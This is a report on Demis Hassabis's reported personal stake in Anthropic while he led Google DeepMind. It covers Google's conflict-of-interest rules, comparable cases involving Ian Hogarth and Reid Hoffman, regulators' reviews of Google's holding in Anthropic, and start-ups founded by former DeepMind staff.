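| Dividing up chips | Press less hard for Gemini's share | Influence, but no final say | Probably less influence |
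| Releasing models | Delay a Gemini model that would take customers from Claude | Formally in charge, with Kavukcuoglu doing much of the daily work | Adviser to Kavukcuoglu's teams |
| Hiring | Let Anthropic recruit good researchers without a fight | In charge of the unit | Kavukcuoglu leads the unit |
| Setting partnership terms | Support low prices or generous investment | Unknown; Google Cloud led on computing deals | Unknown |
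| Agreeing on safety measures | Favour terms that suit Anthropic | Strong influence as head of the laboratory | Probably still strong |

Chips are the clearest source of conflict because Google is short of them. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* describes Google researchers waiting for TPUs while contracts with Anthropic and Meta take up capacity. Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher, told Bloomberg that "every TPU has three suitors" inside Google.

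Hassabis was one of the people asking for chips, so a conflict of interest could have made him argue less forcefully for Gemini, but he could not have given Anthropic the chips. Pichai spends an hour each week reviewing how much computing power each team and project uses, according to ARPU, a technology newsletter. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, spoke for Google in October 2025 when Anthropic announced its deal for up to one million of Google's TPU chips. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* describes Kurian as the winner of a desperate fight for computing power between Gemini and Google Cloud.

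Hassabis had much more power over Gemini itself. Pichai put the Gemini app team under him, according to TipRanks' *Google moves Gemini app team to DeepMind unit in reorganization*, so he oversaw both the models and one of the main products built on them. That control weakened before he gave up the chief executive title. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that Kavukcuoglu had become Google's chief AI architect and answered directly to Pichai in that role, though he still answered to Hassabis as DeepMind's technology chief. Peers wrote in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day before August 2026. Any conflict over Gemini was therefore probably sharpest between the April 2023 merger and mid-2025.

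Safety agreements may be the exception to this decline. Hassabis told staff in August that he wanted to "help influence what is to come", and a chief scientist with few daily duties has time to talk to other laboratories. Someone who owns part of two rivals loses less if both agree to slow down, because neither company has to spend as much on racing the other. A personal stake could therefore make an executive more willing to accept limits that the public would welcome, but also too ready to accept limits that hurt Google more than Anthropic.

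### Whether the stake influenced any decision

The Financial Times did not name any decision that the investment had affected, and neither did Semafor's *AI industry’s tight-knit leadership class reinforced*.

Anthropic received huge numbers of Google's chips while Gemini fell behind, but Google's commercial interests explain this better than Hassabis's reported stake does. Anthropic pays for its chips, Google Cloud is judged by its sales, and Hassabis ran the team that went short of chips. Google also lost John Jumper to Anthropic, as Nolan reported, but it lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI in the same period, and there is no sign that Hassabis helped either of them leave.

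Gemini's record under Hassabis also makes it seem unlikely that he went easy on rivals. SemiAnalysis describes Gemini 3 Pro as arguably the best model in the world in November 2025, and strong enough to push OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to declare a "code red". This is fairly good evidence against a large distortion in Hassabis's decisions but weak evidence against a small one, because a slightly weaker request for chips or a slightly lower offer to a departing researcher would leave no public trace.

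### Google's rules on personal investments

Under Google's code of conduct, employees should avoid personal investments in competitors or business partners when the investment "might cause, or appear to cause" them to act in a way that could harm Google. The code does not ban all investments in competitors. Anthropic is both a competitor and a business partner. Because the rule covers appearances, an investment can be a problem even if the employee never makes a biased decision.

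Employees have to weigh several things:

- how much their job overlaps with the other company's business, and whether they can influence its dealings with Google;
- how far the company competes with Google;
- how significant the investment is, including relative to their net worth;
- whether the company is public or private;
- what percentage they own, and how much control it gives them.

On the first two, a stake in Anthropic would have looked bad for the head of Google DeepMind at any time since Claude went on sale. On the last, it would probably have looked harmless, since an ordinary angel investor would own a tiny percentage and control nothing. The investment's significance is unknown and may have changed greatly, because a sum that was trivial to a wealthy person in 2021 could have become a large part of their fortune by 2026.

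Investments through a venture capital fund that backs a broad range of companies generally create no conflict, unless the employee controls what the fund buys. If Hassabis's money reached Anthropic through such a fund, Google might not have objected.

An employee who may have a conflict should review it with their manager and with Ethics & Business Integrity, Google's internal ethics office. The office periodically tells a compliance committee which cases it has approved for vice-presidents and above. Cases involving executive officers and directors go to the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance. Google could therefore have a non-public record of Hassabis's investment. The newspaper described the stake as "previously undisclosed", which does not mean that he hid it from his employer.

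Under another part of Google's code, business opportunities that employees discover through their work belong first to Google, unless it agrees otherwise. If Hassabis heard about Anthropic's fundraising through his job, he might have had to offer the opportunity to Google before investing himself. Google also does not want competitors' confidential information, and private companies often send their investors financial updates. An angel investor who ran a rival laboratory would have had to avoid receiving such updates, or at least using them.

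Hassabis's new post at the parent company may also bring him under Alphabet's *Code of Conduct*, which has almost the same test for conflicts of interest. Only the board can waive the code for directors and executive officers. Whether Hassabis counts as an executive officer for this purpose is not public.

The current wording may also differ from the version in force when he invested. Google has not said whether he reported the stake, whether anyone approved it, or whether approval came with conditions. It is therefore impossible to say that he broke the rules, since an investment that Google had reviewed and allowed would comply with them.

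### How a conflict can grow after the purchase

An investment can be harmless at first and later become a serious conflict of interest without the investor doing anything. Google's code of conduct warns employees that a situation can start to present a conflict "as circumstances change".

In 2021 Anthropic had no product, and Google had no stake in it. By the end of April 2023, Google had invested in Anthropic, Anthropic had released Claude, and Hassabis was in charge of the models that would compete with it. Any of these events would have been a natural time to review an earlier investment. The TPU deals of 2025 and 2026 then made Anthropic one of Google's largest customers for computing power.

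Between the Series A and the IPO, the investor's percentage stake falls but its value rises. On Forge's figures, $100,000 bought about 0.016% of Anthropic in the Series A, which dilution would have cut to about 0.0022% on a fully diluted basis by the IPO. For an executive who owned 0.01% of Alphabet throughout, the personal part of the weight (*b/a*) would have dropped from 1.6 to 0.22, so each dollar of Anthropic's profit would have mattered less than before. Yet a 10% rise in Anthropic's share price would have earned that investor $10,000 just after the Series A and $3.2 million at the IPO.

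Giving up the stake also becomes more expensive as its value rises. In May 2023, a Series A investor could have sold at around $1.12 a share, more than four times the purchase price. That investor would have missed a further 74-fold rise by the IPO, which nobody could have known at the time. By 2026, an executive who had put off the decision would have had to give up a far more valuable stake.

### Disclosure, recusal, blind trusts and sale

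Disclosing an interest to an employer, a board or the public doesn't change an executive's incentives, but it lets other people take them into account. If Hassabis had told Pichai about the stake, Pichai could have discounted his advice on Anthropic or asked somebody else. Disclosure works badly if nobody acts on it, and it can make matters worse if the executive then feels free to push their own interests.

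Recusal means staying out of decisions that affect a personal interest. It suits conflicts that come up occasionally, such as a vote on one contract. Hassabis could easily have stayed out of Google's discussions about investing in Anthropic, but he could hardly have recused himself from Gemini, because his job was to compete with other models and nearly every decision about a competing model affects Claude.

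Safeguards of this kind may also fail to satisfy critics. Matt Clifford, the associate of Hassabis who praised his influence in the Financial Times, worked for Anthropic as the executive who deals with governments while chairing ARIA, a British public research agency that licenses Anthropic's technology. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported in September 2026 that he was resigning as chair, despite arrangements to manage his conflict of interest. He agreed to stay until 6 November under safeguards that the article described in much the same terms as the earlier arrangements.

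In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages a person's investments without telling them what it buys or sells. Over time the owner stops knowing what they own, so they cannot favour it. This works well for a varied portfolio of listed shares. But an owner who puts one large private holding into the trust knows what it is and can guess that it is still there, since private shares are hard to sell. The owner still has an incentive to favour that company until the trustee has sold the shares and the owner has reason to think so.

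Selling the shares is the only one of these remedies that sets *b* to zero. The owner gives up any later gains and may owe tax. A private company can restrict sales, and a lock-up can delay them after an IPO. Alphabet's code also forbids employees from using non-public information for personal gain, including by buying or selling shares. A senior Google executive who knew about an unannounced chip deal with Anthropic might have to wait until it was public before selling.

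### Ian Hogarth's sale

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who backed Anthropic early, faced a similar problem in June 2023, when the UK government appointed him to lead its AI Foundation Model Taskforce. He owned shares in companies whose models the government would examine. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the terms it agreed with Ian Hogarth. According to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged to receive no personal gain from them. He also sold his shares in Faculty, an AI company the department had judged out of scope.

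Hogarth could not find buyers immediately, so for a time he would be both an official and a shareholder. The department therefore had the sale price calculated as of June 2023, when he took the job. He would gain nothing if Anthropic's value rose before he sold, perhaps because of something the government did.

Besides the sale, the agreement required Hogarth to recuse himself from buying decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and barred him from sharing non-public information with his outside businesses. He continued to work at Plural, an investment firm, but stayed out of its decisions on AI companies within the institute's scope.

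DSIT has been less strict about passive investments. Its published terms for one appointment let the appointee keep interests in funds where they were only a passive minority investor, as long as they left those interests unchanged. At six months, DSIT and the appointee would decide what to do about anything still unsold. Google's code makes a similar allowance for funds the employee does not control.

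Kalaycı (2026) reported in *Ian Hogarth, Hisselerini Satarak 10 Milyon Dolar Kaybetti* that Hogarth sold his shares during 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest and said that corruption cases during the pandemic had influenced him. Kornaraki reported that Hogarth put the cost of selling at $10 million or more.

A small holding could have produced that loss. If he sold at about $1.12 a share, the Series C price from the month before his appointment, each share would have been worth $82 more at the IPO. A $10 million loss would then require about 122,000 shares, which he would have sold for about $137,000 in 2023.

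Hogarth's case shows that an early Anthropic investor could sell in 2023, even though the company was private, but not that Hassabis had a duty to do so. Hogarth was a public official who could affect the whole industry, and the conduct code for public bodies required him to declare his interests. Hassabis worked for a company that could decide privately how much risk to accept. But Google had its own reasons to care, because the head of its AI laboratory could harm it in ways an outside official could not.

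### Reid Hoffman's departure from OpenAI

Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, dealt with a conflict of interest by giving up a position and keeping his investments. He announced in March 2023 that he was leaving the board of OpenAI, which he had backed and advised since 2015. According to Malay Mail (2023), his venture capital firm, Greylock, was funding companies that paid to use OpenAI's software, such as Tome, which made a presentation tool. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was building technology similar to OpenAI's.

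Hoffman said OpenAI's board had avoided conflicts until then. He worried that his seat might appear to give some companies an economic advantage, NECN reported, and said leaving would settle the matter for both OpenAI and Greylock's companies.

Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) later reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that Altman had insisted Hoffman leave. Hoffman had played down his role at Inflection, saying he had helped set it up largely for the benefit of its co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman.

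Semafor's Reed Albergotti thought Hoffman had a point. Inflection's failure would have made no material difference to Hoffman's wealth or reputation, so he had little reason to leak OpenAI's secrets or sabotage it. Removing people with conflicts of interest can also remove useful knowledge, and OpenAI lost an experienced director when Hoffman left. Its board shrank from nine members to six in the following months, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman. Albergotti speculated that Hoffman might have had the stature to prevent this.

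The argument about wealth would help Hassabis only if his stake was small compared with the rest of his fortune. Inflection was also a much weaker competitor to OpenAI in 2023 than Anthropic is to Google now.

Hoffman stayed on Microsoft's board, even though Microsoft was also developing AI products. Meyer (2023) reported in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* that corporate governance experts wanted some of Silicon Valley's most powerful people to step down over such conflicts. He also cited Marc Andreessen, a Meta director whose venture capital firm backs AI start-ups. There was evidently no settled standard for how much of a competitor a senior figure at a technology company could own.

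Hassabis also gave up a position when his role changed in August 2026, but no report connects that change with his investment. The change still reduced the conflict of interest, because he no longer runs Gemini.

### The case for leaving small stakes alone

Wealthy people in technology often invest modest sums in companies their acquaintances start. Hogarth, for instance, had invested in several young AI companies before the government hired him. It is rarely clear early on which companies will matter. If employers made staff sell every small investment related to their work, they could drive away the people who understood the field best. They would also discourage experts from funding research they thought valuable, such as Anthropic's early work on AI safety.

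Google owns part of Anthropic and gains when it does well, so an executive who wants Anthropic to succeed is not simply working against their employer. Chip contracts and marketplace fees align the two companies' interests further. An executive who helped Anthropic might be serving Google even if they were also enriching themselves.

An executive's personal stake in Anthropic fits Google's interests when a decision helps both companies, such as selling Anthropic chips that Google does not need. It fits less well when one company's gain is the other's loss. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so other owners receive more than 86 cents of each extra dollar that Anthropic earns. If Gemini's researchers and Anthropic both want the last batch of chips, someone at Google has to judge which use is worth more to Google, and a personal stake would give that person a reason to prefer Anthropic.

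Such investments are common, which is also a better defence of buying the shares than of keeping them. Backing a small, safety-minded research group in 2021 would have been easy to justify, but keeping the shares after April 2023, while running a direct competitor, would have needed a better reason or at least Google's informed consent. Google could settle that point by saying whether and when its ethics office reviewed the stake, without revealing how much Hassabis invested.

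## Competition law and Google's holding in Anthropic

Google profits when Anthropic wins customers, including customers it takes from Gemini. That gives Google a reason to compete slightly less hard, even though its shares carry almost no votes. British and American authorities have examined the relationship since 2024. The US Justice Department briefly sought a court order requiring Google to sell its shares, but nobody has forced it to sell. The rules that could apply to an individual shareholder such as Hassabis are narrower and probably don't cover a small passive stake.

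### Why shares without votes concern regulators

Partial ownership of a competitor can soften competition between the two companies, even without control. If the owner of one café holds a share in another on the same street, she loses less by raising her prices, because some of the customers who leave will go to the other café and she receives part of its profits.

A company that holds shares in a rival may also see the rival's accounts, plans or forecasts. If it knows when the rival will launch a product, it can time its own launch to match without any agreement between them. Google can also learn about Anthropic through their cloud contracts.

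Supply contracts can also bring leverage, because a supplier that could delay deliveries might discourage a customer from cutting prices or entering a market the supplier wants for itself. Google's shares in Anthropic reduce its incentive to do this, since holding back chips would lower the value of its own investment. But Google would bear only about a seventh of any fall in Anthropic's value, and it might gain more than that through Gemini.

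### A price example

*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) distinguishes the financial interest a stake can bring, which is a claim on the other company's profits, from the corporate control it can bring, which is power over that company's decisions. A merger brings both. Google has a large financial interest in Anthropic and, on the public evidence, very little control.

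The financial interest changes what Google loses when a customer leaves Gemini:

profit recovered per lost customer = ownership share × fraction of lost customers who go to the rival × rival's profit on each

Economists call the middle term, the share of Google's lost customers who switch to Anthropic, the diversion ratio. If 30% of the customers Google loses by raising a price switch to Anthropic, and Anthropic earns $40 on each, Google recovers 0.134 × 0.30 × $40 = $1.61 per lost customer.

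Suppose Gemini has 1,000 business customers paying $100 a month, and Google earns a $40 profit on each. Google raises the price by $2 and loses 49 of them. The 951 who stay pay $1,902 more, but Google loses $1,960 in profit from the 49 who leave, so the increase leaves it $58 worse off. If Google's Anthropic shares also earn it $1.61 for each lost customer, or about $79 in total, it comes out $21 ahead.

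The holding could affect whether the price increase is profitable only if the increase drove away 48 or 49 customers. With fewer losses, it would be profitable even without the shares, and with more, it would lose money even with them.

Control would matter much more than the shares alone. The table assumes that each company earns $40 per customer and that 30% of the customers who leave one company go to the other. It shows how much the company setting the price gains or loses for each customer who leaves, excluding the extra money from customers who stay.

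| Google's position | When Gemini's price rises | When Claude's price rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shares in Anthropic | Google loses $40.00 | Anthropic loses $40.00 |
| 13.4%, no control | Google loses $38.39 | Anthropic loses $40.00 |
| 13.4%, with full control | Google loses $38.39 | Google gains $6.64 |
| Full merger | Google loses $28.00 | Google loses $28.00 |

If Google could set Claude's price with 13.4% of the shares, it would bear $5.36 of each $40 that Anthropic lost and gain $12 through Gemini. It would then profit from driving Claude's customers away, while a full owner would not, because it would bear the whole $40. A small stake with control can therefore harm competition more than a merger. This is why regulators put so much effort into determining whether an investor has influence, and why it matters that Anthropic's founders and its trust, rather than its business partners,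 choose the board.

Salop and O'Brien also adapted the index that regulators use to measure market concentration, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. If Google had a hypothetical 20% of some market and Anthropic 30%, a merger would raise the ordinary index by 2 × 20 × 30 = 1,200 points. A 13.4% stake without control would raise the adapted index by 0.134 × 20 × 30, or about 80 points. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger in a concentrated market is harmful if it adds more than 100 points. Large enough market shares would put the stake's effect above that threshold.

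### Why AI markets may not fit the example

The example assumes that Anthropic keeps its price and product unchanged, that Google can predict where its customers will go, and that both companies earn a steady profit on each customer. AI markets change too quickly for any of these assumptions to be safe. A new model can change where customers go within weeks, and many businesses use several models at once, so they may move part of their work instead of leaving.

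Profit per customer is uncertain too. If Anthropic lost $10 on each new subscriber, Google's share would be a loss of about 40 cents per customer who left Gemini. But investors may value a new customer at far more than $40 if they expect years of growth. When Anthropic is short of chips, it might not be able to serve the customers Google turned away.

The formula also leaves out Google's fees for selling Claude. If Google kept $30 of each $100 sale, and one in six of the customers who switched to Claude bought it through Google Cloud, the fees would average $1.50 for each customer Gemini lost. Both figures are assumptions, but the commercial contracts could plausibly soften competition about as much as the shares do.

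AI companies also compete on the quality of their models, perhaps more than on price. A company that owns part of a rival might spend less on research instead of charging more, and that would be harder to detect. Google shows little sign of this and has continued to spend heavily on Gemini. In some economic models, passive stakes also help rivals keep prices high without an explicit agreement, because a company that starts a price war reduces the value of its own investment. This works best when companies sell similar products and can easily see each other's prices, but large AI customers often negotiate private terms.

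Real-world evidence on shared ownership is disputed. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, warned that the empirical studies behind the policy debate were poorly connected to economic theory, and that economists had not settled how ownership turns into control. His warning concerned investment funds that own shares in several competitors, rather than one competitor owning part of another, but it is still a reason to treat the $1.61 as an illustration of an incentive, not an estimate of Google's actual effect on prices.

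### The UK decision of November 2024

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has published the most detailed official analysis of Google's holding. It invited comments from 30 July to 13 August 2024, opened a formal inquiry on 24 October and announced on 19 November that it had no power to review the partnership as a merger (CMA, *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*, 2024).

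Under the UK rules then in force, the CMA had to establish that the companies had come under common ownership or control, and that the deal was big enough, before it could consider whether a completed deal harmed competition. A deal could meet the size test through either UK turnover or the companies' combined share of a UK market. A time limit also applied, normally four months from completion or from when the main facts became public.

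The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence", the ability to affect another company's commercial policy, which a company can have with well under half of the votes. In its full decision, *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA looked for evidence of material influence in Google's shareholding, its role as a supplier and source of funds, and the companies' internal documents.

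Google had no votes and no right to a board seat, but a side letter gave it the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The companies first signed the letter in October 2022, four months before Google's investment became public. The CMA accepted that such rights could help an investor influence a company. But other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google.

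The CMA noted that Anthropic bought computing power from Amazon as well as Google, sold Claude through several channels and raised money from many investors. The internal documents showed a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it concerned technical work to carry out the contracts. None of the agreements required Anthropic to get Google's consent before acting.

The partnership also failed the turnover test, because Anthropic's UK sales were no more than £70 million. The CMA left the market share question open because it had already decided that Google lacked influence. PYMNTS's *Google-Anthropic Partnership Gets UK Antitrust Regulator Approval* reports that the CMA had decided Amazon's case two months earlier on size alone, because Anthropic's UK turnover was too small and the evidence did not show that Amazon and Anthropic together supplied 25% of any UK market. The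 CMA found that it lacked jurisdiction in both cases; it did not find that either partnership was good for competition.

The CMA had access to internal documents, so its finding on influence is stronger evidence than anything a prospectus could provide. But it learned of the side letter only on 18 April 2024, while examining Amazon's partnership, and it limited its decision to Google's partnership "in its current form".

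That form has since changed a good deal. Anthropic would now easily meet the turnover test, even though the UK raised the threshold to £100 million in 2025. If Britain supplied 1% of Anthropic's $33.2 billion revenue for the first nine months of 2026, that would be $332 million, more than twice the threshold. Google has also become a more important supplier. In 2024 the CMA could point to Amazon as Anthropic's main cloud provider, but Anthropic's minimum payments to Google now average about $16.5 billion a year, against $11 billion to Amazon.

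The CMA would still need to find that Google has material influence over Anthropic. More non-voting shares alone would not give Google that influence, so a new case would have to rest mainly on the computing contracts. If the CMA treated the November 2026 purchase as creating a new merger situation, it would normally have until about 20 March 2027 to send the case for an in-depth investigation.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

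The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began studying AI partnerships in January 2024, under its chair, Lina Khan. It ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information, under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Khan was looking for evidence that the large technology companies demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusive deals in return for their money, according to Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024).

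FTC staff published their report on 17 January 2025, three days before Khan's time as chair ended. It covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Across the three, staff found that cloud companies had received significant rights to equity or revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or a degree of control or exclusivity. They also found that AI developers had committed to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

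The staff said the partnerships could make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other AI developers to obtain, raise the cost of changing cloud provider, and give the investors sensitive technical and business information unavailable to others. They did not conclude that Google or any other company had broken the law, and they set no conditions on the partnerships. Their concerns about switching and information have become more relevant as Anthropic's contracts have grown.

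The CMA asked whether Google could already influence Anthropic's policy, while the FTC's staff asked how such deals might affect the whole market, including companies outside them. Even if a partnership left Anthropic free to set its own strategy, it could make it harder for a smaller developer to get the chips it needed.

### The Justice Department's demand that Google sell

In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. The Justice Department proposed remedies on 20 November, the day after the CMA's decision. They would have required Google to sell its Chrome browser and give up its interests in Anthropic and other companies whose AI products could compete with its search engine.

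The department argued that a company with an unlawful monopoly should not own part of the companies most likely to challenge it, since people were starting to ask chatbots questions they used to type into a search engine. It did not have to prove that buying the Anthropic shares was illegal. Softer competition was a particular worry because Google had far more to lose in search than it could gain through a minority stake in Anthropic.

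Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, said that the proposals as a whole would discourage the company from investing in AI. Anthropic also objected, telling the court in February 2025 that a forced sale would hurt its ability to raise money and help its larger rivals, including Google.

The department dropped the demand on 7 March 2025, saying that a forced sale could have unintended consequences in a changing industry. It asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Google's 14% of Anthropic was worth roughly $8.6 billion at the valuation set in that month's funding round.

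Mehta's remedy of September 2025 did not require Google to sell Chrome or its Anthropic shares. He barred Google from exclusive distribution deals for products including its search engine and the Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Hendrix (2026) noted in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup* that a second federal judge, who had found Google an illegal monopolist in advertising technology, also declined to break up the company.

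Former officials Wheeler and Baer (2025) called for forward-looking rules in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*. In *Too little, too late* (Baer and Wheeler, 2026), they argued that enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets. Google's holding is a fair example, since its value rose about seventeenfold between the dropped demand and the IPO, partly because Google invested another $30 billion.

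### Regulators in 2026

By early December 2026 no competition authority had announced a formal review of Google's enlarged holding. One reason may be that Google probably did not have to file anything for its Class N shares, since the US requirement to report large share purchases before completing them applies to voting shares. The authorities can still challenge a purchase that nobody had to report.

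The FTC has been investigating Anthropic over AI safety rather than its ownership. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that on 26 October, the day the company published its prospectus, the agency sent demands for executives' testimony.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current chair, also has doubts about AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they can agree to limit AI development. Chatbot subscribers sued several of these companies in September over an alleged agreement to slow down, but that case does not concern shareholdings. Ferguson's remarks and the lawsuit are little help in predicting how the FTC would treat a stake like Google's.

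### Khan's criticism and the case for the investments

In the week of Anthropic's IPO, Khan told Axios that the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about, as Lichtenberg reported. Some critics have concerns beyond competition. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) considers what the financing ties mean for workers and retirement savings, including the savings of people who own no AI shares.

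Anthropic acknowledged conflicts of interest with its cloud partners in its prospectus, which supports part of Khan's argument. In 2024, however, it told the CMA that it did not base its commercial strategy on how its decisions might affect its investors' other businesses, and the CMA's review of the documents supported this. Nobody outside the companies can check whether this is still true after two years of much larger contracts.

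Defenders argue that the investments created competition by funding a rival that might otherwise have stayed small. Training leading models is extremely expensive, and few investors could provide both money and chips. Without both, Anthropic might not have become a strong alternative to Gemini and ChatGPT. A ban on such investments could also push a developer to sell itself to a large technology company, which would end competition between the two.

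Microsoft set a precedent in 1997 when it bought $150 million of non-voting Apple shares, a purchase Lichtenberg compared with the Anthropic stakes. Apple was short of money and competed with Microsoft in personal computers. The investment helped Apple recover, and Apple later became a far stronger rival.

This argument is most convincing for Google's early money. By November 2026 Anthropic could raise more than $80 billion from the public, so it hardly needed Google's last $10 billion to survive. It probably still needed Google's chips, but Google could have sold them to Anthropic without owning any shares.

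Khan is right about the incentives, but nobody has published evidence that Google's shares have raised prices, held back Gemini or changed a decision at Anthropic. Competition in late 2026 looks fierce. The main questions for a new review would be how Google divides up scarce chips and who inside Google can see Anthropic's information. Requirements such as fixed delivery terms and separate teams could reduce those risks without making Google sell its shares.

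### When the law could reach an individual

Two parts of the Clayton Act, a 1914 US competition law, could in principle apply to someone who works for Google and owns shares in Anthropic.

Section 8 bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies at the same time, with exceptions for small companies and minor overlaps. An officer is someone the board elects or chooses. The rule is meant to stop one person from coordinating two rivals or carrying secrets between them. If two companies become competitors after the person's appointment, the law generally allows a year to resolve the problem.

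Hassabis has no known position at Anthropic, so Section 8 would not cover him, whatever his rank at Google. Owning shares does not count as serving a company, even if they are worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The rule would become relevant if he joined Anthropic's board while serving as an officer of Alphabet.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US law on mergers, prohibits buying any part of a company if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. It exempts people who buy shares "solely for investment" and do not use them, by voting or otherwise, to reduce competition. Courts and regulators have historically been lenient with passive stakes, partly because of this exemption.

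The exemption has limits. The chemical company DuPont bought 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and supplied it with paints and fabrics. The government sued 30 years later, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that DuPont had used its shares to gain an advantage over other suppliers. The court added that even shares bought purely as an investment could break the law if the owner later used them to harm competition. That precedent is more awkward for Google, which supplies Anthropic and has had consultation rights, than for an angel investor. But DuPont had votes and close ties to GM's management, and Google has neither at Anthropic.

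A small personal stake would probably qualify for the exemption if Hassabis bought it for profit or to support research and stayed out of Anthropic's management. His job makes this less certain. Regulators are warier of calling an investment passive when the investor is a competitor, and although Hassabis himself does not compete with Anthropic, he ran the Google unit that did.

Even without the exemption, the government would have to show that his purchase could substantially lessen competition. That would be hard to show for an ordinary angel investment, particularly one made before Gemini and Claude existed. In the price example, a shareholder with 0.005% of Anthropic would gain 0.06 cents for each lost Gemini customer. The personal incentive could still be significant for an executive who owned little of Alphabet.

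Sharing confidential information could create a legal problem whatever the size of the stake. If an investor received Anthropic's pricing plans and passed them to Google, this might violate the separate US ban on agreements that restrain trade. Nobody has reported that Hassabis received such information from Anthropic.

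## Start-ups by former DeepMind staff and Hassabis's investments in them

Former DeepMind researchers founded more than a dozen companies between 2021 and May 2026 and raised at least $14 billion for them, according to databases the Financial Times cited. Hassabis is reportedly an angel investor in two companies founded by former colleagues, Inflection AI and Ineffable Intelligence, and in the start-up incubator Entrepreneurs First. His investments in Inflection and Entrepreneurs First were public years before the newspaper reported the one in Anthropic. They make the Anthropic report easier to believe because they show that he backed young technology companies while working at Google, including one that later competed with it.

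### What the $14 billion includes

The newspaper's examples include Isomorphic Labs, the drug design company that Hassabis founded while staying at DeepMind. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) describes it as an Alphabet company formed to commercialize AlphaFold. Pratty's *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1bn* (2026) credits the idea to Hassabis and Colin Murdoch, Isomorphic's former president.

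Isomorphic raised $600 million in 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026, about a fifth of the $14 billion total. DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, invested in the second round, as did two of its investment funds, GV and CapitalG, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026).

Several of the other companies had only one founder from DeepMind. Arthur Mensch of Mistral worked there, but his two co-founders came from Meta. Gabriel Pereyra, a former DeepMind researcher, started Harvey with a lawyer, Winston Weinberg. AMI Labs' best-known founder, Yann LeCun, was previously Meta's chief AI scientist, so the company's link to DeepMind must come through somebody else. Crediting DeepMind with all the money these companies raised exaggerates its role in them.

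A count based on founders can also leave companies out. The founders of Cusp.ai, which searches for new materials, had not worked at DeepMind or Isomorphic, but a person close to the company told the newspaper that about one in three of its employees had.

The $14 billion total is plausible as a sum of money raised. Isomorphic, Inflection, Ineffable and AMI Labs together raised about $6.3 billion before the article appeared. Harvey raised $600 million in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and Mistral and Reflection AI each raised about $2 billion in a single round that autumn. These amounts add up to roughly $11 billion, not counting Mistral's and Reflection AI's other rounds or any smaller company.

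The table covers the main companies that the newspaper named and four with funding news since then.

| Company | Founder and link to DeepMind | Business | Money raised | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch, former researcher | Language models | €1.7 billion in September 2025 alone | Valued at €11.7 billion in that round |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, former researchers | Language models and coding agents | $2 billion in October 2025 alone | Valued at $8 billion in that round |
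| Harvey | Gabriel Pereyra, former researcher | AI for lawyers | $600 million in the first half of 2025 | Valued at $5 billion by mid-2025; another round reported that October |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, from Meta; DeepMind link unclear | AI that learns how the physical world works | $1.03 billion | Raised the money in early 2026 |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Former staff whom the newspaper did not name | Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability | Unclear | Operating in September 2026 |
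| Inflection AI | Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind | Chatbot, later AI for businesses | $1.5 billion | Microsoft hired almost all its staff in 2024 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, led reinforcement learning | Superintelligence | $1.1 billion | Valued at $5.1 billion in April 2026 |
| Isomorphic Labs | Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind | Drug design | $2.7 billion from 2025 to 2026 | Hassabis is still in charge |
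| Emulate | Former researchers on Genie, which generates virtual worlds | AI that simulates environments | In talks for up to $700 million | Talks reported in September 2026 |
| Metis Reasoning | Thore Graepel, co-creator of AlphaGo | More reliable AI | Said to be raising a large round | Launched in October 2026 |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean and three other senior Google researchers | Automating research | $1.2 billion | 43 staff in December 2026 |
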